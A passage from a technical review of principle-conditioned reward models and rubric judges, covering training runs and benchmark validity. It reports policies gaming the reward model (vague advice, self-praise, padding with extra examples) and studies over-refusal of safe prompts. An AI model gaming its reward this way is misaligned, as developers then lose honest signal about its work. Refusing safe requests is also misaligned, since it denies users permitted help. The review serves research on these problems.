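where P(p | x) is the probability of drawing principle p for prompt x. In the example about the blue sky, the short answer leads by 1 point under "be brief" and the long answer leads by 2 under "explain fully". If the software draws each principle half the time, the long answer leads by 0.5 on average. The toy policy with β = 0.5 then gives the long answer 73% of the time, a compromise not far from the one it learned from a principle-blind reward model.

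The developer can change this compromise without collecting any data, by changing how often the software draws each principle. If it draws "be brief" 90% of the time, the short answer's average reward is higher by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and the policy gives that answer 80% of the time. The developer can also use different proportions for different kinds of prompt, so that the policy learns to be brief with customers and thorough with researchers.

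### Dromedary-2

Sun and colleagues trained their assistant, Dromedary-2, with PPO and drew three principles at random for each prompt from a list of 14. This list differed from the one they had used to train the reward model. They added principles about handling numbers correctly, protecting personal information and explaining why a nonsensical question makes no sense, and they dropped "Concise".

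If all the principles were equally likely to be chosen, each would apply to about a fifth of the prompts. The researchers made "Consistent Reasoning" more likely for reasoning prompts and "Ethical" more likely for red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers.

The principles weren't the only source of reward. To make up for the labelling model's weakness at judging helpfulness, the researchers added two rewards that a program could calculate. One went to responses in the same language as the prompt. "Multilingual" was already on the list of principles, so the text alone evidently hadn't been enough. The other depended on length:

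length reward = c × (tokens in the response / 1,024)

with c = 5 for general questions and c = −2 for reasoning questions. On a general question, 200 extra tokens earn 0.98 points. If the reward model's scores keep their Bradley–Terry scale, that turns an even contest between two responses into a 73% preference for the longer one.

The table gives results from 2023 on MT-Bench, whose 80 tasks each consist of a question and a follow-up. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

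| Model | First question | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 6.34 | 6.91 |
| Dromedary-2 after reinforcement learning | 7.77 | 6.96 | 7.37 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 7.04 | 6.73 | 6.88 |

Dromedary-2 already matched LLaMA-2-Chat before reinforcement learning, which then raised its score by 0.46. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also graded, LLaMA-2-Chat did better, beating an older OpenAI model 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Dromedary-2.

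The length reward probably explains part of the improvement on MT-Bench. Sun and colleagues introduced it because users and well-trained language models tend to prefer longer responses, and a language model did the grading. They don't report a run that used the length reward without the principles.

The improvement in truthfulness is harder to attribute to length. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 89% to 98%. Evasive answers can count as truthful, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 75% to 84%. Dromedary-2 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

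### Stopping exploits with new principles

In early training runs, the policy found three ways to score well without giving better answers:

- It gave high-level advice instead of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own response.
- It taught too much, for example by adding a similar worked example after solving a maths problem.

The third habit may have come from the principles themselves, since the list asked for educational and comprehensive answers.

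The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Meta did this weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and wrote one new principle against each habit. The scoring template puts these new principles before the ones drawn from the list. If they accompany every prompt, as the template suggests, each applies about five times as often as an ordinary principle.

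This takes much less work than a week of annotation, though a person still has to spot each habit. The researchers suggest that language models could eventually describe the habits instead.

They call the new principles "markedly effective". Their best evidence is the test in which a principle against self-comment made the reward model penalise self-praise, but they tested the reward model on only that one of the three principles. They also don't report how often the policy showed each habit before and after the change. The other two principles quite plausibly worked too, but applying "give a concrete solution" requires more judgement than spotting self-praise.

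### Principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues ran 20 to 50 steps of PPO on LLaMA-2-70b without first teaching it to act as an assistant. Each run used one of three sets of principles. The helpful set was the usual list of 14. The harmless set had 11, including one about politely declining to help build a bomb, and the honest set had eight, including one about admitting mistakes.

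They tested the resulting policies on HHH Alignment, the same 221 pairs used to test Prometheus. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each policy chose the better response.

| Category | Before training | Helpful set | Harmless set | Honest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90 | 92 | 86 | 92 |
| Harmless | 91 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| Honest | 77 | 77 | 79 | 80 |
| Other | 88 | 77 | 77 | 88 |
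| Overall | 86 | 84 | 84 | 88 |

Each set produced the best or tied-for-best score in its own category. But a category has only about 55 pairs on average, so a two-point gain is about one pair. The largest changes are the 11-point drops in the "other" category under the helpful and harmless sets, and only the honest set improved the overall score. The test is also indirect, because the policy chooses between two given responses after being trained to write its own.

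With the harmless set, the policy scored slightly below LLaMA-2-Chat and ChatGPT, which both scored 95 on harmlessness. One explanation the researchers offer is that they trained on ordinary conversations, while the other two models may have been trained on prompts designed to provoke harm. The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of principles. A policy learns very little from a principle about bombs when the user asks for a cooking recipe, because every reasonable response satisfies the principle.

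Sun and colleagues also tried to make LLaMA-2-Chat refuse fewer harmless requests. They removed the safety principles from the list and trained the model for 100 steps, which raised its MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95. The paper presents this as evidence of fewer false refusals, but MT-Bench doesn't measure refusals, and a gain of 0.07 could easily be noise.

### One principle for refusals

Yu and colleagues tested refusals more directly. They wrote one principle with several goals in order of priority. Under it, the policy should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and refuse gently, offering an alternative where possible. This principle was not one of the 200 they had written to train and test RewardAnything.

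They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward and none of the dataset's preference labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B the same way with a conventional reward model from Skywork, chosen for its high score on the safety pairs in RM-Bench.

The main test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer of the safe prompts than either the original Qwen3-8B or the policy trained with Skywork's model. It still refused most of the unsafe prompts, but more of its refusals were sympathetic and suggested an alternative. GPT-4.1 also judged its answers to MT-Bench questions to be better than those of the other two models.

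This is reasonable evidence that a developer can change how an assistant refuses by writing a paragraph. It's weaker evidence that RewardAnything is the better reward model, because Skywork's model had no information about the developer's preference for gentle refusals. The case study also doesn't compare the trained policy with an untrained Qwen3-8B that receives the principle as an instruction, which would be far easier to set up. Training would still have some advantages if the two behaved equally well, since the prompt wouldn't need to include the principle in every conversation.

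### NVIDIA's alignment run

Wang and colleagues used a different principle for each training example. They reused their reward model's training data, which pairs each prompt with a principle taken from people's comments on earlier responses. A coding prompt, for example, might come with "code readability". These principles are much more closely related to their prompts than randomly chosen ones would be, so the policy can learn which qualities people care about in different kinds of request.

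Qwen3-32B wrote four responses to each prompt, and NVIDIA's generative reward model reasoned about each response before returning a log-odds score. This training run took 864 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, which was longer than it took to train the reward model. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
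|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Trained with the Bradley–Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained with the principle-conditioned model | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |

Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult questions, mostly about coding and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini, so a score of 50 means the two models are equally good. The principle-conditioned reward model raised the policy's score by 11.6 points, and the Bradley–Terry model raised it by 3.5. The confidence intervals are about ±1.5 points, so the 8.1-point difference is too large to be chance in the grading.

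On WildBench, the Bradley–Terry model made no real difference, while the principle-conditioned model improved scores in every category, from 1.4 points in coding to 4.7 in data analysis.

### What the comparisons isolate

The reward models in these comparisons differ in much more than whether they read a principle.

| | Yu and colleagues: conditioned | Yu and colleagues: ordinary | NVIDIA: conditioned | NVIDIA: ordinary |
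|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Training labels | Rankings from four language models | Preference pairs | Yes-or-no verdicts from written comments | Preference pairs |
| Reasons before scoring | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reads a principle | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The reward model's reasoning could account for much of NVIDIA's result. Arena Hard v2 mostly tests whether answers are correct, and a reward model that works through a problem should be better at rewarding correct answers. NVIDIA's generative model beats the Bradley–Terry model on the correctness tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But it scored only 83.8 on PrincipleBench, NVIDIA's test of judging by a stated principle, while the Bradley–Terry model, which can't read the principle, scored 89.5. Better principle-following is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

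Wang and colleagues could have run a cleaner test with the models they had. Their scalar principle-conditioned model is much closer to the Bradley–Terry model, since both started from the same model, were trained on similar data and do no reasoning. They used the scalar model to train a policy, but that policy was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of Qwen3-32B, and they report no Bradley–Terry run to compare it with. The policy's WildBench score rose from 52.5 to 59.2 and its Arena Hard v2 score from 5.7 to 11.9.

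The researchers describe this policy as substantially worse than the one trained with the generative model, and attribute the difference to the generative model's reasoning. But the Llama policy started 38 points behind on Arena Hard v2, which explains most of the gap. On WildBench it gained 6.7 points, more than twice as much as Qwen3-32B gained with the generative model, though a weaker policy also has more room to improve.

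Yu et al. and Sun et al. also had principle-blind versions of their reward models, but neither group reports using one to train a policy. An even simpler test would be to keep the same reward model and shuffle the principles among the prompts. If the policy improved just as much, the content of the principles couldn't be the reason for the improvement.

Language models also graded most of the outcomes, and some of these graders weren't independent of the training. GPT-4.1 judged answer quality in Yu and colleagues' case study, and it was one of the four models whose rankings RewardAnything had learned to reproduce. A policy trained to satisfy RewardAnything may therefore have learned to produce the kinds of answers that GPT-4.1 ranks highly.

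Wang and colleagues avoided GPT-4.1 as the judge for Arena Hard v2 because it ranked seven OpenAI models at the top. They also left out the benchmark's correction for length and formatting. They found that the correction depends on which other models' results the user has stored, so DeepSeek R1's corrected score fell from 58.0 on the official leaderboard to 50.1 in their rerun. That is a good reason to leave the correction out, but without it, longer or better-formatted answers could have contributed to the 55.6. A reward model that often judges by "clarity" might well encourage such answers.

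### Rubrics for long-running agents

Later systems apply supplied criteria to an AI agent's work as well as to chatbot answers. *AdaPRA*, from October 2026, describes a judge for agents that enter Kaggle data-science competitions. An agent may take hundreds of actions, and its mistakes don't always show in the record of those actions. In one case, a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence, and the agent produced a valid-looking file that labelled all 158,538 voice clips "unknown".

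The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts with 19 rubrics, such as one that requires the agent to compare its first working model with a stronger type of model. Every 10 or 20 turns, it inspects the agent's actions and files and can run its own code to check them. It gives each rubric two scores from 0 to 1: the probability that the agent has satisfied it and its importance at this stage. The agent receives a report on the rubrics with a probability below 0.6 and an importance of at least 0.5, along with suggested fixes. The judge detected the silent recordings because every clip had the same predicted probabilities.

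Here, unlike in the training runs, the agent sees the criteria it is failing and its weights never change. The rubrics affect its behaviour only while the judge is applying them.

The table shows the agent's average percentile on Kaggle's leaderboards, counting the best of five attempts at each task. The agent is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters. The persistent workspace lets it keep its files and notes between attempts.

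| Setup | Easier tasks (38) | Harder tasks (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Persistent workspace | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Persistent workspace and judge, fixed rubrics | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Persistent workspace and judge, adaptable rubrics | 69.0 | 36.1 |

On the easier tasks, two-thirds of the improvement came from the workspace, but on the harder ones the judge contributed more. The harder tasks are the fairer test, because the researchers derived most of the rubrics from earlier attempts at the easier ones. Kaggle's scores come from hidden test data, so the results don't depend on ratings from a language model.

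These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. The agent did worse with DataPRM, a different judge that checks each step without rubrics, than with the workspace alone. But DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters, and none of the main comparisons includes Claude advising the agent without rubrics, so some of the benefit may come from having a capable model review the work. The gain from adaptable rubrics is easier to interpret because the judge is the same in both conditions. Letting the judge write new rubrics for each competition added 4.3 points on the harder tasks.

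Other researchers adapt rubrics while training a policy, which automates part of what Sun and colleagues did by hand. According to *AdaPRA*, RubricEM adds and removes criteria during training, and Shao and colleagues revise their rubrics to limit reward hacking. Removing criteria seems harder than adding them. AdaPRA's judge could add, rewrite or retire rubrics, and across four sets of runs it added 177, rewrote one and retired none. The judge has little basis for retiring rubrics because it doesn't measure whether they improve the agent's results. *AdaPRA* proposes training the agent on the judge's feedback so that the agent would need less supervision.

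## Benchmarks of whether the supplied principle is followed

Benchmarks can test whether a reward model follows its principle, and they take less compute than training a policy. Most of the training runs also changed too many things at once to settle that question. In a benchmark, researchers give the reward model a principle and some responses, then count how often its choices match the labels. That score means little without a score on the same items from a model that isn't shown the principle. If that model already scores 90%, reading the principle can add at most 10 points.

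The table shows results from three benchmarks that supply a principle with every item, in percent.

| Benchmark | Principles from | Labels from | Models compared | Blind | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Bench (2024) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Prometheus 2 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| RABench (2025) | Researchers | Four language models, checked by people | RewardAnything | 67.4 | 81.9 |
| PrincipleBench (2025) | Researchers | People | NVIDIA's scalar models | 89.5 | 91.6 |

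Only the figures for Prometheus 2 come from a single model. RewardAnything's blind score comes from a version trained without principles, and NVIDIA's comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on preference pairs.

### Labels that don't depend on the principle

Preference Bench has 1,998 pairs of responses. GPT-4 wrote each response to match a particular score under a criterion, and the correct choice is the response with the higher intended score. Prometheus 2 chose correctly on about two more pairs when given the criterion than when it was left out.

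Prometheus 2 is not unusual in this. Pitis and colleagues tested nine models on Preference Bench with and without the criterion, and including it raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point. On their own reversal test, RPR, the criteria raised the same models' accuracy by an average of 34 points. The models could use a criterion when they needed one, but Preference Bench hardly ever required it. A response written to deserve a score of 2 is probably worse overall than one written to deserve a 5, so a judge can usually identify it without knowing the criterion.

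A developer who relied on Preference Bench scores could choose a poor reward model. Prometheus 2 leads that benchmark with 95.1%, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct (92.9%) and GPT-4 Turbo (86.0%), but it scores more than 10 points below both on RPR's criteria.

Multifaceted Bench, which has several system messages for the same prompt, is a better test. The nine models scored between 49.6% and 57.3% without the system message, and the best score with it was 78.7%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark's unchecked labels.

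### Labels from language models

For RABench, Yu and colleagues set aside 50 of their 200 handwritten principles and took prompts from RewardBench, leaving out its responses and labels. Ten language models wrote responses intended to follow the given principle. The four language models that labelled RewardAnything's training data then scored and ranked these responses, and the consensus algorithm used for that data merged their judgments. RABench scores a model by the share of response pairs it puts in the same order as the merged ranking.

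Two human annotators then checked whether each merged ranking reflected the principle, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 rankings that both accepted, which are equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.57. If both accepted the same share of rankings, these figures imply that each accepted about 85% and that about a fifth of the rankings failed the check. People might reject a similar share of RewardAnything's unchecked training labels.

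The check is also rather lenient, because the annotators saw a finished ranking instead of making their own. Each list has eight or nine responses on average, and a person may well accept a plausible order for that many, even if they would have swapped the fourth and fifth.

Reward models that don't see the principle still do much better than chance on RABench. Besides the version of RewardAnything without principles, Yu and colleagues tested three conventional reward models, which scored 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4%. The best of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored about the same as Qwen3-8B, a general model that was given the principle in its prompt and scored 71.3%. On safety prompts, FsfairX scored 82.6%, only 1.8 points below RewardAnything.

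The principles help explain this. Examples include rewarding responses for an encouraging and helpful tone, a well-organised flow of information, and coherent thought. Most users want these qualities, so an ordinary reward model has already learned to score them highly.

The scores at the top of the table are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 leads with 82.5%, followed by RewardAnything with 81.9% and DeepSeek-V3 with 80.7%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are two of the four models that helped to make the labels. When the longest chain of agreed preferences came from GPT-4.1's ranking, the label also used GPT-4.1's order for the responses outside the chain. RewardAnything was trained on labels that the same four models made in the same way, but for different principles and prompts. Its 81.9% therefore measures how well it predicts the consensus of those four models. If all four wrongly treated longer responses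 as more thorough, RewardAnything would score higher for making the same mistake, unless the human annotators noticed.

The comparison with the blind version of RewardAnything holds despite this circularity, because the blind version learned from the same labels and could pick up the same preferences. The 14.5-point gap between the two versions is better evidence of principle-following than the 81.9%.

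RewardAnything's lead over its base model is less clear than it looks. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, and if a ranking has no ties, tau follows directly from the accuracy:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs = 2 × accuracy − 1

GPT-4.1's accuracy of 82.5% implies a tau of 0.650, close to the reported 0.649. For two other models, the reported tau is higher than their accuracy implies. Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 71.3% implies 0.426, but its reported tau is 0.530, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 0.601 instead of 0.456. A likely explanation is that some of these two models' outputs were unusable, and the researchers counted them as wrong for accuracy but left them out of tau. If so, the reported taus imply an accuracy of about 76.5% for Qwen3-8B's usable rankings and 82.6% for RewardAnything's. The difference between them is then about 6 points instead of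 10.6, and the rest of the training gain comes from producing a complete ranking every time.

### Ten pairs out of 487

PrincipleBench has the most trustworthy labels of the three because they came from people who judged each response separately. While collecting preference data, NVIDIA had asked annotators yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained repetitions or missed key information. Wang and colleagues reworded seven of these questions as principles. They kept a pair only if all three annotators agreed about both responses and exactly one response, the correct choice, satisfied the principle. The 487 pairs cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages, with up to ten earlier turns in a conversation.

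The paper gives percentages for each principle, from which it is possible to reconstruct the counts.

| Principle | Pairs | Conditioned model correct | Bradley–Terry model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 135 | 136 |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 84 | 86 |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 82 | 79 |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 56 | 53 |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 39 | 35 |
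| Clarity of expression | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Language compliance | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 487 | 446 | 436 |

The conditioned model leads the Bradley–Terry model by 2.1 points, or ten of the 487 pairs. With that many pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points for the conditioned model's score and 2.7 for the Bradley–Terry model's, so the two intervals overlap.

Comparing the intervals is a crude test, because both models judged the same pairs. Only the pairs on which exactly one model was right can show a difference between them. Suppose the conditioned model alone was right on b pairs and the Bradley–Terry model alone on c, so that b − c = 10. If the two models were equally good, each of these b + c pairs would be a coin flip. The chance of a split at least this uneven is then:

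| c | b | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 2% |
| 5 | 15 | 4% |
| 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 20 | 30 | 20% |

The paper doesn't report b or c, but c must be at least 3, because the Bradley–Terry model leads by two pairs on accuracy and one on requirements. The overall ten-pair lead is significant at the 5% level only if c is no more than 5. A value that low seems unlikely for two models that learned from different labels and made 41 and 51 mistakes. Coding prompts account for nine of the ten pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model is three pairs ahead on general chat.

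Even a significant lead would not show that the conditioned model uses the principle. The two models differ in their training labels as well as their inputs, and better labels could easily raise the score by ten pairs. Wang and colleagues could have checked by rerunning the conditioned model with the wrong principle for each pair. Its accuracy should fall if it uses the principle.

The Bradley–Terry model's 89.5% is more informative than the gap. All seven principles describe faults that hardly anyone wants, such as repetition or an answer in the wrong language. The response with the fault is usually worse overall, so general quality predicts the label. PrincipleBench is therefore a good test of whether a reward model detects these faults, but a weak test of whether its standard changes with the principle. It also doesn't test new principles, since clarity, accuracy and relevance are the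 most common words in the conditioned model's training data.

### Why the generative models scored lower

Every scalar model that Wang and colleagues tested on PrincipleBench scored at least 87.5%, including three that don't read a principle. The generative models did worse:

| Generative model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's principle-conditioned model | 83.8 |
| NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | 82.1 |
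| RM-R1, 32B | 73.9 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 73.5 |
| R3, 14B | 67.2 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. As on JudgeBench, a model that compares two responses gets credit only if it is right in both orders. The rule's effect has a limit, however. If a model is right in both orders on a share s of the pairs, it is right in at most one order on the rest, so its average accuracy is at most

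s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2

This limit is 86.8% for RewardAnything and 83.6% for R3. Both are below the Bradley–Terry model's 89.5%, so the rule can't account for the whole difference. The rule doesn't apply to NVIDIA's principle-conditioned model, which judges one response at a time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that generative reward models give too much weight to correctness. Developers usually build them from reasoning models, which are trained to produce correct answers in mathematics and code, so their reasoning may start by checking the answer and give too little weight to clarity or repetition. NVIDIA's generative model scores higher than its scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which fits this explanation.

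The idea that these models are preoccupied with correctness fits the results for individual principles less well. Such a model should do best on "accuracy of facts", but that is RewardAnything's worst principle, at 61.7%. It scores 82.1% on avoiding repetition and 87.5% on using the right language. NVIDIA's generative model also scores lower than the scalar one on accuracy, at 84.0% against 89.4%. Perhaps these models concentrate on logical correctness rather than on checking facts, but then the idea explains much less.

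Other differences could matter as much. The scalar models have 70 billion parameters, and the generative ones have between 8 and 49 billion. NVIDIA's models were also trained on the same family of human annotations as the test, while RewardAnything and R3 were not. R3 is further handicapped because its training rubrics for pairs contained no criteria. Scores that depend on written reasoning also vary from one run to the next, which could lead NVIDIA's generative model to misjudge some close pairs.

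### Supplying a principle to a test of correctness

RM-Bench and JudgeBench come with no principles, so whoever runs the test writes them. The labels record which response is correct or, for RM-Bench's safety prompts, which one handles the request properly. In RM-Bench, the same language model wrote both responses, and one contains a subtle error introduced on purpose. The responses also vary in style, so that on hard pairs the wrong answer looks more impressive. Yu and colleagues used one principle throughout, which puts factual accuracy above presentation and length. Wang and colleagues chose a principle for each category.

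| Model | Reads a supplied principle | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's conditioned generative model | Yes | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| R3, 14B | Yes | 84.9 | 60.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | No, writes its own | 83.9 | 66.0 |
| NVIDIA's conditioned scalar model | Yes | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | Yes | 83.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| NVIDIA's Bradley–Terry model | No | 78.5 | 68.9 |

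A high score on RM-Bench or JudgeBench is weak evidence that a model follows the supplied principle. RM-R1, which writes its own criteria, beats two of the principle-conditioned models on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, both scalar models that are not given a principle beat RewardAnything and R3, though the pairwise judges again had to pick the better response in both presentation orders.

One result on RM-Bench hints that stating a standard helps. NVIDIA's conditioned scalar model scores 80.5% on the hard pairs, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. On the easy pairs, where the correct answer is also the more impressive one, the conditioned model scores lower, at 85.5% compared with 89.2%. This pattern would be expected if the model stopped rewarding style because the principle specifies only accuracy. But training on accuracy labels could have the same effect even if the model didn't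 use the principle at test time.

Wang and colleagues' JudgeBench results provide an accidental test of whether a reward model follows the supplied principle. For the reasoning questions, they supplied the principle "ethical compliance". Two answers to a logic puzzle are normally equally ethical, so a model that applied this principle faithfully should score close to 50%. Their scalar model scored 74.5%, compared with 69.4% when they supplied "accuracy of information" instead, a difference of five pairs out of 98. The model seems to judge these answers by their correctness whichever principle it is given. This raises its JudgeBench score, but a benchmark of principle-following should count it as a failure.

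RewardAnything's RM-Bench score is also in dispute. Yu and colleagues report 86.4, but the benchmark's leaderboard team noticed that this doesn't match the scores for the four domains.

| | Prompts | RewardAnything | RM-R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Code | 228 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Safety | 441 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Average of the four domains | | 83.1 | 83.9 |
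| Average over all prompts | | 86.4 | 88.2 |

The RewardAnything paper compares its RM-Bench score of 86.4 with 83.9 for RM-R1, but the two scores are averaged differently. Wang and colleagues found that 86.4 is the average over all prompts, which gives more weight to mathematics and safety because they supply 73% of the prompts. The 83.9 is the average of the four domain scores, which is RM-Bench's official method. Either method would be reasonable if applied to every model, but RM-R1 is ahead under both, so the paper's claim to the best result on RM-Bench depends on mixing them.

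### One criterion at a time

A developer who uses a long rubric as a reward needs the yes-or-no verdict on each criterion to be right. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,486 items, each containing an instruction, a response and one criterion, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest. The criteria come from existing instruction-following benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all of them. The responses are ordinary outputs from nine open models, so their failures are realistic.

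Six language models produced the labels in stages. Four of them (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first judged each response against its whole list of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed and had the same models judge the remaining criteria one at a time and give reasons. If the four now agreed, the item went into the Easy set, which has 2,034 items. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons and decided. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed became the Hard set, and the researchers dropped the rest.

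Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response meets and its accuracy on criteria that the response doesn't meet. A judge that always outputs "Yes" therefore scores 50%. The table shows selected results on the Hard set, including those for the newest models tested.

| Judge | Hard set (%) | Part in making the labels |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 | Made the final decision |
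| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | Made the final decision |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | One of the four that disagreed |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | One of the four that disagreed |

How the Hard set was built partly explains this ranking. It includes only items on which the four first-stage judges disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on every item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were therefore bound to look weaker than models that had no part in choosing the items. By contrast, every label in the set is a verdict that o3 once gave. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdicts, but it scores only 73.6% when it judges the items again without seeing the other models' reasons, so it either relied on those reasons the first time or is quite inconsistent.

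GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro had no such advantage or disadvantage, so the 27-point gap between them is better evidence that judges have improved. Judges may have little room left to improve on this benchmark. The labelling procedure matched human judgments 85.4% of the time in a preliminary test on disputed items and 85.0% of the time in a check of 160 finished items. If the Hard set's labels are about that accurate, a judge that always gave the human answer would score around 85%, which the best models already do.

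Pan and colleagues also compared judging each criterion separately with judging the whole list at once. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% on separate criteria and 70.4% on whole lists. This comparison is biased towards judging criteria separately, because the benchmark includes only items on which whole-list judging had produced a disagreement, and because GPT-4.1's own verdicts on separate criteria helped determine the Easy labels. Qwen2.5-32B, which took no part in the labelling, also scored higher on separate criteria (77.4% against 69.9%), though the choice of items still favours that method.

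The choice of judge can change a result substantially. On CFBench, a set of instructions with several constraints, three judges graded the same model's responses, checking all the constraints at once without reasoning. The share of constraints judged satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge to 80% with GPT-4o. Judging each constraint separately, with reasoning, narrowed the range to 62–74%.

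The RubricEval paper reports no blind baseline, so it is unclear how well a judge could score by recognising good responses alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 65.2% on the Easy set. The same model usually failed to change its verdict when Bagaria and colleagues reversed a medical criterion, so a stronger judge might well have done better in their experiment.

### What a sound test needs

As a shortcut, a judge can ignore the principle and recognise good responses, or ignore the response and guess from the principle. Bagaria and colleagues showed that the second shortcut can work. They trained a small medical language model, PubMedBERT, to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of about 43,000 HealthBench criteria, without seeing the responses. Its scores were above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8, even after corrections for unequal numbers of passes and failures. They take this as a sign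 of bias in the rubrics, but an accurate judge's verdicts could also be easy to predict, because few responses will meet a criterion that demands an exact dose. Whether or not the rubrics are biased, a benchmark shouldn't reward a judge for guessing from the principle alone.

One design defeats both shortcuts. Take two responses and two principles, and choose them so that each response satisfies a different principle:

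| | Principle p | Principle q |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | Yes | No |
| Response B | No | Yes |

As with any reversal, a judge that ignores the principle scores exactly 50%. So does a judge that ignores the response, because under each principle it gives both responses the same verdict, which is right for only one of them. The reversals in RPR have this structure, although the model chooses between the responses instead of judging each one. Pan and colleagues used half of this structure, changing the response but not the criterion, in a set of 506 items for checking their labelling procedure. GPT-4.1 edited each response as little as possible to reverse the verdict on its criterion, and people checked the edits.

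Researchers who have only an ordinary test set can look for reversals in it. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several kinds of media, asked each model for its preference without a criterion, then separated the items where that preference matched the label from those where it conflicted. A model that ignored the criterion would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 26.32% on the conflicting items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 18.50%, so both mostly followed the criterion. Some of the drop may have occurred because the conflicting group also includes items that the model finds difficult. *DyCoRM* (2026), on judging generated images, recommends that benchmarks report the share of their items that are reversals.

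A judge could still change its verdict because of new wording rather than new meaning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) controls for this by giving the judge three versions of a rubric: the original, one with a criterion paraphrased, and one with the same criterion changed to favour a particular response. In a hypothetical example, the judge's margin for that response is 0.2 under the original, 0.3 under the paraphrase and 1.7 under the changed criterion. Changing the meaning moves the margin by 1.5, while paraphrasing moves it by only 0.1. If the two shifts were about equal, the judge would be responding to the wording.

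The blind control should be the same model without the principle, so that nothing else differs. Roy and colleagues include this comparison in their audit of rubrics, and *RubricBench* keeps the judge and its settings fixed while changing the rubric. A second control, with principles shuffled among the items, would show whether the principle's content matters or whether giving the judge any extra instruction improves its judgments.

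Reversals also reduce the number of pairs a test needs. Suppose a conditioned model is really 2 points better than a blind one, as on PrincipleBench, and exactly one of them is right on 8% of the pairs. Researchers would need about 1,600 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. With reversals, the difference might be 30 points, and then about 40 pairs would be enough even if the models disagreed on half of them. The money saved by using fewer pairs could pay for people to label the responses before seeing a model's verdict. Agreement among language models is a poor substitute for these labels because judges can agree on a flawed interpretation, as Roy and colleagues point out.

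The responses should also resemble those the reward model will score in training, which may be much harder to tell apart than RPR's pairs. Even a realistic accuracy test may not predict which reward model trains the better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that letting judges give finer-grained ratings often improved the trained model but didn't consistently make their judgments more accurate.

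## How the wording and gaps of a principle affect the verdict

A reward model can apply a principle faithfully and still give the wrong score if the developer wrote the wrong principle or one that doesn't settle the case. Pitis and colleagues use a simple bound to distinguish this kind of error from poor judgement by the model.

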